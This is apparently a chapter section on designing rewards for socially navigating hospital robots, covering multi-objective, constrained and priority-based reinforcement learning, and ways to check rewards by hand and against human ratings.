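Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can represent everything a designer wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, predict future mess and encourage children to make less of it. They also wrote that a single number can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives.

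Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every possible gain on the second. An agent that observes each objective separately can also prepare for a change of priorities by learning about several possible priorities at once, which an agent that observes only the total can't do.

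The corridor example supports the criticism of weighted sums, but a single-number reward could still work. The designer could reward the robot at the end of each encounter with the lower of its two scores. That reward would be 4 for sharing and 0 for rushing or waiting, so the robot would share. The drawbacks are that the reward arrives late, depends on the whole encounter and fixes the balance between the two objectives before training.

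The original hypothesis also offers little help in designing a reward. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so two equally capable robots could treat the nurse very differently. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, makes the related point that a person still has to define the reward.

The *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

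One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A rule about passing people raises the same difficulty. Suppose a hospital doesn't mind whether its robot keeps left or right, provided it does the same in ward A and ward B. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right in ward A, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards in ward B. Ignoring discounting, the returns satisfy

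$$V_{LL}+V_{RR}=(a_L+b_L)+(a_R+b_R)=(a_L+b_R)+(a_R+b_L)=V_{LR}+V_{RL}$$

The scores of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as the scores of the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones. The designer can avoid this problem by choosing one side for the whole hospital, or by including in the robot's state the side it used earlier.

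Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment, which no designer has for a busy ward. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. A reward that correctly expresses a rule in one hospital may therefore fail in another.

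*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under its interpretation of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. This result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. For each axiom, the table adds a reason that a designer of a hospital robot might reject it.

| Axiom | What it requires | Why a designer might reject it |
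|---|---|---|
| Completeness | a ranking, or a tie, between any two outcomes | the designer can't weigh a patient's delay against a nurse's fright |
| Transitivity | no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | few designers would |
| Independence | mixing two options with the same third outcome leaves their ranking unchanged | the hospital limits average intrusion |
| Continuity | if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | no gain in speed is worth any extra risk of a collision |
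| Temporal γ-indifference | putting the same step before two histories only scales the difference between them | comfort depends on how close the last pass was |

Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate independence. Suppose the robot must average no more than 1 second of intrusion per encounter. A careful pass scores 4 for efficiency with 1 second of intrusion, and a hasty pass scores 10 with 2 seconds. The careful pass is better because the hasty one breaks the limit. If the robot instead stays parked in half of all encounters, with no efficiency and no intrusion, careful passes in the other half give averages of 2 for efficiency and 0.5 seconds of intrusion, while hasty passes give 5 and 1 second. Both now meet the limit, so the hasty passes are better.

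*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that anyone who writes a reward function assumes continuity and completeness, and so rules out values that can't be compared or traded against each other. Bowling and colleagues report that earlier work has shown vector rewards can express strictly more than scalar ones, but only by violating at least one axiom.

These results don't prove that a robot among people needs a vector reward, because a designer can often repair a single reward by adding memory to the state or scoring whole encounters. A stronger, practical argument for separate objectives is that a hospital may want to change the balance between them after training.

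### One policy with adjustable weights

A *preference-conditioned policy* takes the weights as an extra input. Training usually works as follows:

1. The program draws random preference weights for a simulated run.
2. The policy receives these weights along with its sensor readings.
3. The simulator calculates a reward for each objective, and the learning method combines them using the weights for that run.
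4. After many runs, the policy has practised with weights from across the whole range.

A user can then change the weights and immediately get different behaviour. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), the designer of a learned navigation policy usually fixes its social behaviour in advance, and policies that allow this kind of change are the established exception. But the policy still maximises a weighted sum for each setting of the weights, so in the corridor example it would learn to rush and to wait but not to share.

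Dance and Choi (2020), of NAVER Labs, built an early version of this approach for a café robot. Their policy takes seven numbers as input. Four limit the robot's forward and turning speeds and accelerations. The other three set the shortest acceptable time to collision and the penalties for going below it and for making an emergency stop. The speed limits are firm because the program scales the robot's commands to fit them, whereas a penalty would only discourage speeding.

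The researchers trained the policy once in simulation. In three types of environment, it earned about as much reward as policies trained separately for individual settings. To choose a setting for serving drinks, they had five people each compare 20 pairs of trajectories. A model of the participants' preferences selected informative pairs and recommended a setting after the 100 comparisons.

The same five people preferred the recommended setting in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. The alternatives were random settings from a range that an expert considered plausible, so this was a fairly easy test. Dance and Choi report that their method also did better than expert-tuned settings, but this evidence came from simulation. They left differences between people's preferences to future work.

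### Distance, efficiency and a demonstrated style

In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) combined adjustable weights with a demonstrated driving style. Their reward vector has four entries.

| Entry | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core task | 125 per metre of progress, −1,000 for a collision | always 1 |
| Distance | from 0 at 2 m from the person to −10 at 0.3 m | adjustable |
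| Efficiency | −10 on every step | adjustable |
| Demonstration | from −10 to 0, according to how closely the robot matches the demonstrated style | adjustable |

The printed formulas for progress and demonstration have their signs reversed. The three adjustable weights add up to 1. The robot makes five decisions per second. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so total progress earns the same amount however long the robot takes, and the efficiency weight determines how much it hurries.

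The weights determine how much delay the robot should accept to keep its distance from a person. The distance penalty is about 3.5 at 1 m. With equal weights on distance and efficiency, avoiding one step at 1 m from the person is worth about a third of a step of delay. With weights of 0.9 on distance and 0.1 on efficiency, it is worth about three steps.

The demonstration was a preset pattern, not a recording of a user. The robot drove straight at the person, turned left when it was 1 m away, circled them and continued to the goal. The researchers chose this pattern because it conflicts with both of the other aims. They trained a policy to copy it, added increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions and ranked the less noisy runs higher. They then trained a reward model on those rankings.

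They tested 33 combinations of weights in simulation, with 100 runs each, and the robot reached its goal in all 3,300 runs. Two comparison policies that received the same weights but learned from the combined reward succeeded in only 45% and 55% of runs. The successful policy estimated the future reward for each objective separately. It also used a different learning algorithm and several other training aids, so the separate estimates may not explain the whole gap, and Dance and Choi's policy worked well without them.

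When all the adjustable weight was on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m. A robot trained only on the core task came within 0.64 m. But the first robot also drove closer to obstacles, and the researchers acknowledge that it had a higher risk of hitting them. A fixed weight on the core task therefore doesn't make collision avoidance an absolute priority.

The policy also worked on two physical robots, a TurtleBot 2 and a Toyota Human Support Robot, without collisions. Both changed their paths as the weights changed, although the TurtleBot wobbled at the highest distance setting. The system supplied the exact positions of the person and the goal, which removed a major source of error.

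The simulated person stood still throughout training. In later tests with a person walking towards it, the robot swerved more sharply and followed the demonstrated pattern less closely. The policy receives the person's position but not their speed, which may partly explain this. The researchers measured the robot's paths but did not ask anyone whether the paths felt comfortable.

### From a request to a set of weights

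Few nurses would know what to do with a distance weight of 0.8. Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) therefore let people write requests in ordinary language, which their system converts in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks through the robot's camera and reports the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present.
2. A language model turns the request into a rule for that setting, such as keeping further from people in a kitchen, and stores it with an explanation.
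3. Another language model reads the scene and the stored rules and produces four weights, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed.

The navigation policy then follows the weights. This keeps the slow language models away from the steering.

The researchers compared the generated weights with their own hand-picked weights for 27 scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best language model had an average error of 0.10 and the worst 0.44. In a separate study, 24 people rated the rules from the better of two models 6.35 out of 7 on average for interpretability. The robot never ran the weights generated in that study, so the ratings cover the written rules and explanations, not the driving.

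The researchers then ran a Toyota robot five times in each condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. The last column shows estimated travel time, which is average path length divided by average speed.

| Place and request | Distance from people | Path length | Speed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 1.01 m | 2.82 m | 0.23 m/s | 12 s |
| Office, more distance | 1.25 m | 2.66 m | 0.17 m/s | 16 s |
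| Office, slower | 1.07 m | 2.83 m | 0.09 m/s | 31 s |
| Kitchen, no request | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 0.24 m/s | 14 s |
| Kitchen, more distance | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 0.09 m/s | 43 s |
| Kitchen, more efficient | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 0.09 m/s | 33 s |
| Supermarket, no request | 0.94 m | 2.31 m | 0.20 m/s | 12 s |
| Supermarket, more distance | 1.23 m | 3.28 m | 0.12 m/s | 27 s |

The robot kept further away in all three places when someone asked it to, but in the kitchen this roughly tripled the travel time. Asking for efficiency in the kitchen gave the shortest path but more than doubled the travel time. Efficiency here means taking a short route, which is probably not what a person in a hurry means by it. Readable weights don't guarantee predictable behaviour, because changing one objective can affect the others.

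The three stages take about 9.6, 5.9 and 3.3 seconds. The robot keeps moving under its old weights in the meantime, but a nurse walking at 1.4 m/s would cover about 26 m before a new request took effect. The system therefore suits lasting preferences better than complaints made while the robot is passing someone. It can also fail if the vision-language model detects a person who isn't there or misses one who is, since the weights depend on who is present.

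A weight also sets how much distance matters, but not what distance the person wants. *SoGuDiff* lets a user separately set the requested value of a style and how strongly the robot follows it.

### Maximising efficiency under a limit

A designer can instead set a limit on intrusion and have the robot be as efficient as possible within it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

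Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, such as the seconds it spends too close to people, and $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve this problem combines the two totals in a Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically:

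$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds of intrusion per run, $\lambda$ is 0.04 and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the robot averages 5 seconds, $\lambda$ rises to 0.07. If the robot then becomes more careful and averages 1 second, $\lambda$ falls to 0.06. The designer chooses a limit in seconds, which is easier to discuss with hospital staff than a penalty of 0.06.

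*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) applies this method to a robot in a crowd. Each person has a circular area around them, and further areas around their predicted positions allow for uncertainty in the predictions. The cost at each step is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any of these areas, so the cost of intruding on one person doesn't shrink when other people are nearby. One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The paper uses a constraint because an ordinary reward has no mechanism for keeping its safety terms within a set range.

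Soualhi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own proxemic reward. Raising its weight made the robot steadily more considerate but eventually overcautious in dense crowds, and no weight guaranteed that the robot would respect people's space. They suggest a constraint as the next step.

The Lagrangian method doesn't give a complete guarantee either. It limits an average over the training crowd, so the robot may exceed the limit while it is learning or in a different crowd. It also doesn't favour sharing in the three-policy example. Suppose the hospital requires an average comfort of at least 4. Rushing in 60% of encounters and waiting in the rest averages (6, 4), which meets the requirement and is more efficient than sharing. For any fixed multiplier, the method also maximises a weighted sum, so it prefers either rushing or waiting to sharing.

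The designer can solve this by setting the cost to 1 for every encounter with comfort below 4. The penalised scores are then $10-\lambda$ for rushing, 4 for sharing and 0 for waiting, so the robot shares once $\lambda$ exceeds 6. The limit now applies to the proportion of bad encounters, so good encounters can't make up for them.

Setting the limit to zero can freeze the robot. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't about social navigation, the multiplier rises whenever the collision cost is above its limit. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never negative, so the paper caps it. A hospital robot with a limit of zero on intrusions would face the same problem, since some people will always walk up to it.

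### Putting objectives in strict order

Under a strict priority ordering, the robot first finds the actions that are best for its most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them, and so on. It therefore never sacrifices a higher-priority objective to improve a lower one. A designer might put avoiding collisions first, comfort second and efficiency third.

Applied strictly, this ordering would keep the robot stationary, because almost any movement near people carries some risk of a collision, and efficiency would never affect the choice. A more practical version sets a threshold for each important objective and treats every result that meets it as equally good. If the comfort threshold is 4, sharing and waiting tie on comfort in the corridor example, and sharing wins on efficiency. This rule selects the policy that no weighted sum could select, provided the designer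 applies it to each encounter and not to the average.

Choosing the threshold takes as much care as choosing a weight. If sharing scored 3.9 for comfort, just below the threshold, the robot would wait, even though the nurse might never notice the difference. The right order of objectives also depends on the job, as with the crash cart and the mail robot.

Sethuraman and colleagues apply priorities to requests. Their system treats reaching the goal and avoiding collisions as non-negotiable, and the language model checks each new request for conflicts with these two objectives. This can stop someone from storing a rule that tells the robot to ignore obstacles. The underlying navigation policy still uses weights to trade off its objectives.

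### What separate objectives cost and what they make easier

A single yes-or-no signal is simple to define but hard to collect. People also tend to praise more than they criticise, as Akalin and Loutfi report, so the signal may understate discomfort. With separate objectives, most of the learning happens in simulation, but the designer has to define and measure each objective first.

| Approach | What learning requires | How to change the balance later |
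|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no signal | many answers from people near the robot | collect more answers and keep learning |
| Adjustable weights | one training run that covers many settings | enter new weights |
| A limit on intrusion | reward and cost measurements, plus an adjustable multiplier | usually retrain with a new limit |
| Strict priorities | separate estimates for each objective | usually retrain with a new order or threshold |

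Adjustable weights are the easiest to correct. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) had 23 people adjust a robot arm's brushstrokes while it painted. Of the participants, 83% preferred the adjustable system to one in which they could only choose a style beforehand, and 82% agreed that it gave them control, compared with 30% for the other version. But painters have time to watch each stroke and try again, unlike a nurse meeting a robot in a corridor.

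Separate objectives can also make a bad encounter easier to investigate. From a log with separate scores, a reviewer can see, for example, that the robot gave up a lot of comfort to save two seconds. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that such a system could also explain what it would have done under a different trade-off. The reviewer could then decide whether to change the weights, improve the robot's estimates or add a missing objective.

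These explanations are only as accurate as the measurements behind them. When distance is a poor proxy for comfort, a simple "no" from the nurse is more accurate.

### When the user and the bystander disagree

Keeping objectives separate leaves open whose preferences the robot should follow. De Heuvel and colleagues designed their system for one person at a time, and the robot follows the preferences of the same person it navigates around. In a hospital, these are often different people. A patient waiting for medicine may want the robot to hurry, while a nurse in the corridor may want it to wait.

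Averaging their preferences doesn't necessarily produce a compromise. If the patient puts all the weight on efficiency and the nurse puts all of it on comfort, the average weight is 0.5 on each objective. With those weights, rushing and waiting both score 5 and sharing still scores 4. The robot would rush or wait, ignoring what one of them wants, and a tiny change in the weights would determine whose preference it followed.

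Existing systems mostly avoid the problem. Dance and Choi combined five people's answers into one setting. In the system by Sethuraman and colleagues, a new request replaces any stored rule that contradicts it, even if the rule came from someone else. The researchers recognise that conflicting requests may cause trouble and suggest asking the user what to do, but that leaves out anyone who isn't a user. Taylor lists combining conflicting advice as an open question for reinforcement learning in general.

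A limit can protect bystanders without giving them control of the robot. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) describes a robot that follows one person through a crowd. The robot has separate costs for straying from that person, getting too close to others and getting too close to obstacles. Each cost has its own threshold, so following the person well can't make up for crowding a bystander.

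A hospital could combine this idea with adjustable weights by setting a minimum level of comfort for everyone the robot passes and letting the patient choose among the policies that meet it. If the minimum were 4 in every encounter, a patient in a hurry would get the robot that shares the corridor, because the policy that rushes would fall below it.

Someone still has to choose the minimum. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such decisions alone, because they usually aren't experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for the robot once it is in use. In a hospital, the staff who meet the robot every day and someone who can speak for patients and visitors should have a say. This group would also need to decide when an emergency justifies a lower minimum.

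## Checking a reward before and after training

A designer can test much of a reward by hand before any robot moves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight such checks and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of which it examines closely. Hospital robots are slower and lighter than cars, but their rewards contain much the same terms for progress, collisions and distance.

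### Reading the formula

The designer starts by writing down everything another team would need to rebuild the problem: the reward formula, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a run. Any gap in this description is a warning sign. Only one of the ten driving papers described all four thoroughly, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors. In the standard navigation reward, a different discount factor or nearness penalty can change which route the robot takes past a nurse.

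The designer should next check whether each term measures an outcome or is only a hint about how to achieve one. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers rewarded hints, such as staying in the centre of the lane. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Similarly, a penalty on a robot's turning rate discourages a quick turn away from a child who runs out. The designer should keep hints separate from outcome terms, report the return from each, and give the hints the potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

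Reading through the terms also shows which aims are missing or duplicated. The eight principles of social navigation are a useful checklist for finding missing aims. Duplicates are harder to spot. For example, a distance penalty and a time-to-collision penalty can both penalize the same close pass, so the robot may avoid it more strongly than the designer intended.

### Comparing pairs of runs

The designer then picks two runs, one of which any sensible person would prefer, and calculates which has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

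The standard navigation reward passes this test because a crash earns −0.25 and a parked robot earns 0, but other navigation rewards can fail it. For example, the reward by de Heuvel and colleagues gives 125 per metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision, so leaving aside its adjustable terms, a robot that crashes after more than 8 m of progress scores higher than one that never moved. On any route longer than 16 m, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

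Progress terms have another flaw. A term that rewards each metre of progress gives the same average to a car that always stops exactly halfway and a car that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather have a cancelled ride than one that always ends halfway, and hospital staff would presumably rather have a medicine delivery cancelled than left in the middle of a corridor.

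### How much risk the reward allows

A reward can rank a crash below a safe run and still make the robot reckless. To find out, the designer compares a safe run with a gamble and looks for the collision chance $q$ at which both have the same expected return:

$$(1-q)\,G_{\text{fast}}+q\,G_{\text{crash}}=G_{\text{safe}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{G_{\text{fast}}-G_{\text{safe}}}{G_{\text{fast}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

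Take the 8-second route past the nurse and the 10-second detour, with the standard reward and a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the fast route either succeeds without incurring a nearness penalty or ends in a collision after 4 seconds, at step 16. The returns are $0.99^{32}\approx 0.725$ for success, $0.99^{40}\approx 0.669$ for the detour and $-0.25\times 0.99^{16}\approx -0.213$ for the collision, so

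$$q=\frac{0.725-0.669}{0.725+0.213}=\frac{0.056}{0.938}\approx 0.06$$

A robot that maximises this reward will accept a collision risk of up to about 6%, or one pass in 17, to save two seconds. If the fast route also includes the four steps at a gap of 0.1 m from the earlier example, the limit falls to about 1.5%, which is still one collision in every 66 passes.

Knox and colleagues used the same method to compare driving with staying parked. For the standard reward on the 8-second route, the limit is $0.725/0.938$, or 77%. For example, before its extra training, Nagahisa and colleagues' rover collided in 60% of its runs with physical pedestrians, yet its average return was 0.129, higher than the 0 it would have received for staying parked out of everyone's way.

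Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These driving figures leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as a learning aid rather than part of the task. Without discounting, both routes past the nurse earn 1, so the robot has no reason to take any risk to save time. The 6% therefore comes entirely from the discount factor, and at 0.974 per step it would be about 14%. Since training usually maximises the discounted return, the designer should do the calculation with and without discounting. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting, shaping and trial-and-error design as sources of misalignment.

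Raising the collision penalty from 0.25 to about 65 would bring the limit down to one in 1,000. With a penalty that large, a robot that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. The hospital still has to decide what risk is acceptable, and it may want a smaller penalty for brushing someone's sleeve than for knocking over a patient.

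### Tuning by trial and error

Designers often train a robot, dislike something it does, change a reward weight and train again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

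They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward. Each person had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose a training method, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

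Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward, for example, gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and −1 when it was both. The agent can earn 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking, so the best policy under this reward is to do that indefinitely and never eat, even though the ranking of situations seems reasonable. Most participants (83%) likewise judged how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

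A navigation designer could easily make the same mistake by giving the robot 0.1 for every step it spends more than 1 m from everyone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waits in an empty corner forever gets a return of 10, compared with at most 1 for reaching its goal.

The second problem was overfitting, or tuning a reward so closely to one training setup that it works poorly with others. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard training methods. This is a fairly loose test for overfitting, since a better result with one method was enough.

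Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reward that works very well for one team may therefore be useless to another that changes only the discount factor.

The study used one toy task, and the researchers knew the correct score. Nobody has such a score for comfort in a corridor, so mistakes there are probably harder to notice. Booth and colleagues recommend using two versions of the reward, a fixed one that defines the task and another that can be tuned to help the robot learn. A careful designer would also reserve some corridors, some crowds and a second training method for the final test.

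### Removing one term at a time

After training, the designer can find out what each term contributes through an ablation study, which means removing the term, retraining and comparing the results. Kou and colleagues did this with their term for the direction people were facing.

Testing a seven-term reward this way requires training eight versions, one complete and seven with a single term missing. At the 2.7 hours per run that Soualhi and colleagues report, three runs of each version would take about 65 hours, which is practical. Francis and colleagues advise running such tests in simulation, because a robot with part of its method missing can behave unpredictably, and trying versions that are likely to fail wastes participants' time.

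If removing a term changes nothing, its weight may be too small or another term may cover the same thing. Such an overlap can make a useful measurement seem unnecessary. The number of people near the robot was one of the better guides to the human scores behind SN26. But when Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues removed these counts from SN26, its average error rose only from 0.160 to 0.165, probably because its measurements of intrusion into personal space carry much of the same information. Removing the intrusion measurements raised the error to 0.191. A designer who suspects an overlap should also test removing both terms together.

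A drop in performance can be misleading too. If the designer tuned the other weights with the term in place, removing it also upsets their balance. Briefly retuning those weights before the comparison makes it fairer.

The trained robot may also have found a loophole in the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest checking odd behaviour by calculating the return for that run and for the same run with the behaviour edited out. If the original run scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. This test would detect a progress reward that a robot can collect by shuffling back and forth.

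### Pedestrians who always make way

Simulated pedestrians can make a bad policy look good. ORCA and social force pedestrians usually react to the robot, so it can learn, as the rover did, to cut in front of people and rely on them to avoid it. If the designer then tests it with the same kind of pedestrian, its success rate is high largely because the pedestrians move out of its way.

Suppose a hospital robot cuts in front of 40 people a day, and one in 20 is looking at a phone and doesn't react. If the robot hits half of the people who don't react, it hits one person a day, but it hits nobody in the simulator, where everyone reacts.

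To test for this, the designer freezes the policy and changes only the people. The robot could face pedestrians who follow a different model, then recorded walkers who can't react to it, and finally a mixed crowd in which some people ignore it. A sharp drop in success, like the rover's when it met people who ignored it, is a bad sign.

Good results with two pedestrian models don't replace this test if the robot trained separately for each. With Nagahisa and colleagues' method, the robot reached its goal in 98.8% of simulated runs with social force pedestrians and 98.4% with ORCA pedestrians. Each policy was tested with the kind of pedestrian it had trained with, so these figures don't show how well it would do with the other kind.

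Either the reward or the training crowd can cause a drop. Retraining on the same reward with less cooperative people helps to distinguish the two causes. If the robot recovers, as the rover partly did, the crowd was at least part of the problem. Further training among people who yield then shows whether the reward also needs a term for making people give way.

A simulator can also measure how much people give way to the robot. The designer runs the same crowd with and without the robot and compares each person's path and arrival time. This comparison will reveal a robot that never hits anyone but delays everyone by three seconds. The measurement isn't possible with recorded walkers.

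Existing tests cover some of these checks. Francis and colleagues describe HuNavSim, whose simulated people can be indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive towards the robot, and DynaBARN, which provides 60 environments with varied patterns of movement. But few of the benchmarks they reviewed in 2023 covered unusual cases well.

### Testing with people

Francis and colleagues recommend using computed metrics to reject bad policies before anyone meets the robot. These metrics include success, collisions, stalled time, path length, jerk, closest distance to a person and shortest time to collision. They also advise reporting the spread of results as well as the averages. Once the robot is reliable, people should judge it using a validated questionnaire. Someone should be ready to stop the robot if its safety system might fail to do so.

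Short questionnaires work better because people answer long ones less reliably. Francis and colleagues suggest answer choices that match the wording of each question, so a question about how safe the robot's motion was would offer choices from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". Repeating the questionnaire shows whether answers are stable. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing, which helps researchers drop unreliable questions.

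The questionnaire in *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) is a possible starting point. It takes 12 questions from Godspeed, an established questionnaire about robots, and adds one on whether the person accepts the robot's general behaviour. All 13 use a five-point scale. The paper recommends asking only the acceptance question in large surveys. The other 12 can help explain a low score.

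Participants shouldn't know which version of the robot they are meeting. Researchers should also record what people do, since someone may slow down or step aside without mentioning it afterwards. Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 runs with a real robot as a rule of thumb, or a number calculated from earlier data. Thirty is often too few, as the rover's inconclusive tests with real pedestrians showed.

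A policy's return can't replace these tests. Training pushes the return up whether or not the reward matches what people want, and if the reward leaves out an aim, failing at that aim doesn't lower the return.

The return is still useful alongside an independent measure. If both are poor, the robot may not have learned well. If the return is high but people dislike the robot, the reward is more likely to be at fault. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards and found that most didn't compare policies by their return, which made it hard to tell whether a problem came from the learning or the reward.

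### Do computed metrics agree with people?

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested how well common metrics match people's opinions. They drove a wheeled Jackal robot through eight situations, such as passing, overtaking and a blind turn, with three controller settings in each. Seventy people watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early it acted to avoid people.

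The researchers sorted the runs into two groups using 11 computed metrics, then sorted them again using people's ratings. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. With all 11 metrics, the index was −0.04, so the two groupings agreed no better than chance.

The best subset of metrics reached 0.54. It combined average speed, average distance to the nearest person, time in the intimate and personal zones, and "social work" per second, a measure based on the social force model. But Trepella and colleagues found this subset by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs. With so many attempts, the best score will partly reflect luck, and they didn't test the subset on new runs.

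Individual metrics were more informative. Distance and time in Hall's zones correlated with friendliness, unobtrusiveness and early avoidance. The researchers expected total turning to correlate with smoothness, but only the time taken to reach the goal clearly did. In the SN26 data, total turning also had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's overall scores. Neither study gives much support for penalising turning to make a robot seem smoother.

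The other correlations are modest too. The strongest hand-written metric in the SN26 comparison had a correlation of −0.42 with people's scores, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in those scores. The correlations were weaker in the hallway study by Jafari and colleagues, although the robot in that study passed the people who rated it. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that watching an animation lacks the psychological effect of sharing a space with a robot.

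Designers can therefore use computed metrics to reject a robot that hits people or keeps driving through their personal space, but these metrics are a poor way to choose between two reasonably good robots. To make that choice, designers have to ask the people the robots pass.

### From symptom to remedy

The table pairs common symptoms with the faults to look for first. Several faults can cause the same symptom, so the designer should change one thing at a time and repeat the test that exposed the problem.

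| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot freezes or blocks the corridor | nearness penalty too large or too wide; no penalty for delaying people | reduce the penalty; penalise delays to others; check how the planner predicts people |
| It risks a collision to save a few seconds | collision penalty too small for the discount factor | recalculate the acceptable risk; raise the penalty gradually |
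| It circles or waits instead of arriving | a reward it can collect repeatedly | remove that reward or use the potential-based form |
| It fails when people stop making way | training crowd too cooperative; no penalty for making people yield | train with a mixed crowd; penalise changes to people's paths |
| Its return is high but people dislike it | poor proxy or missing aim | ask people what bothered them; replace or add a term |
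| It learns well with only one training setup | reward tuned to that setup | fix the task reward; retune only the learning aids |
| Removing a term changes nothing | weight too small or overlapping terms | remove the overlapping terms together, then keep only what helps |
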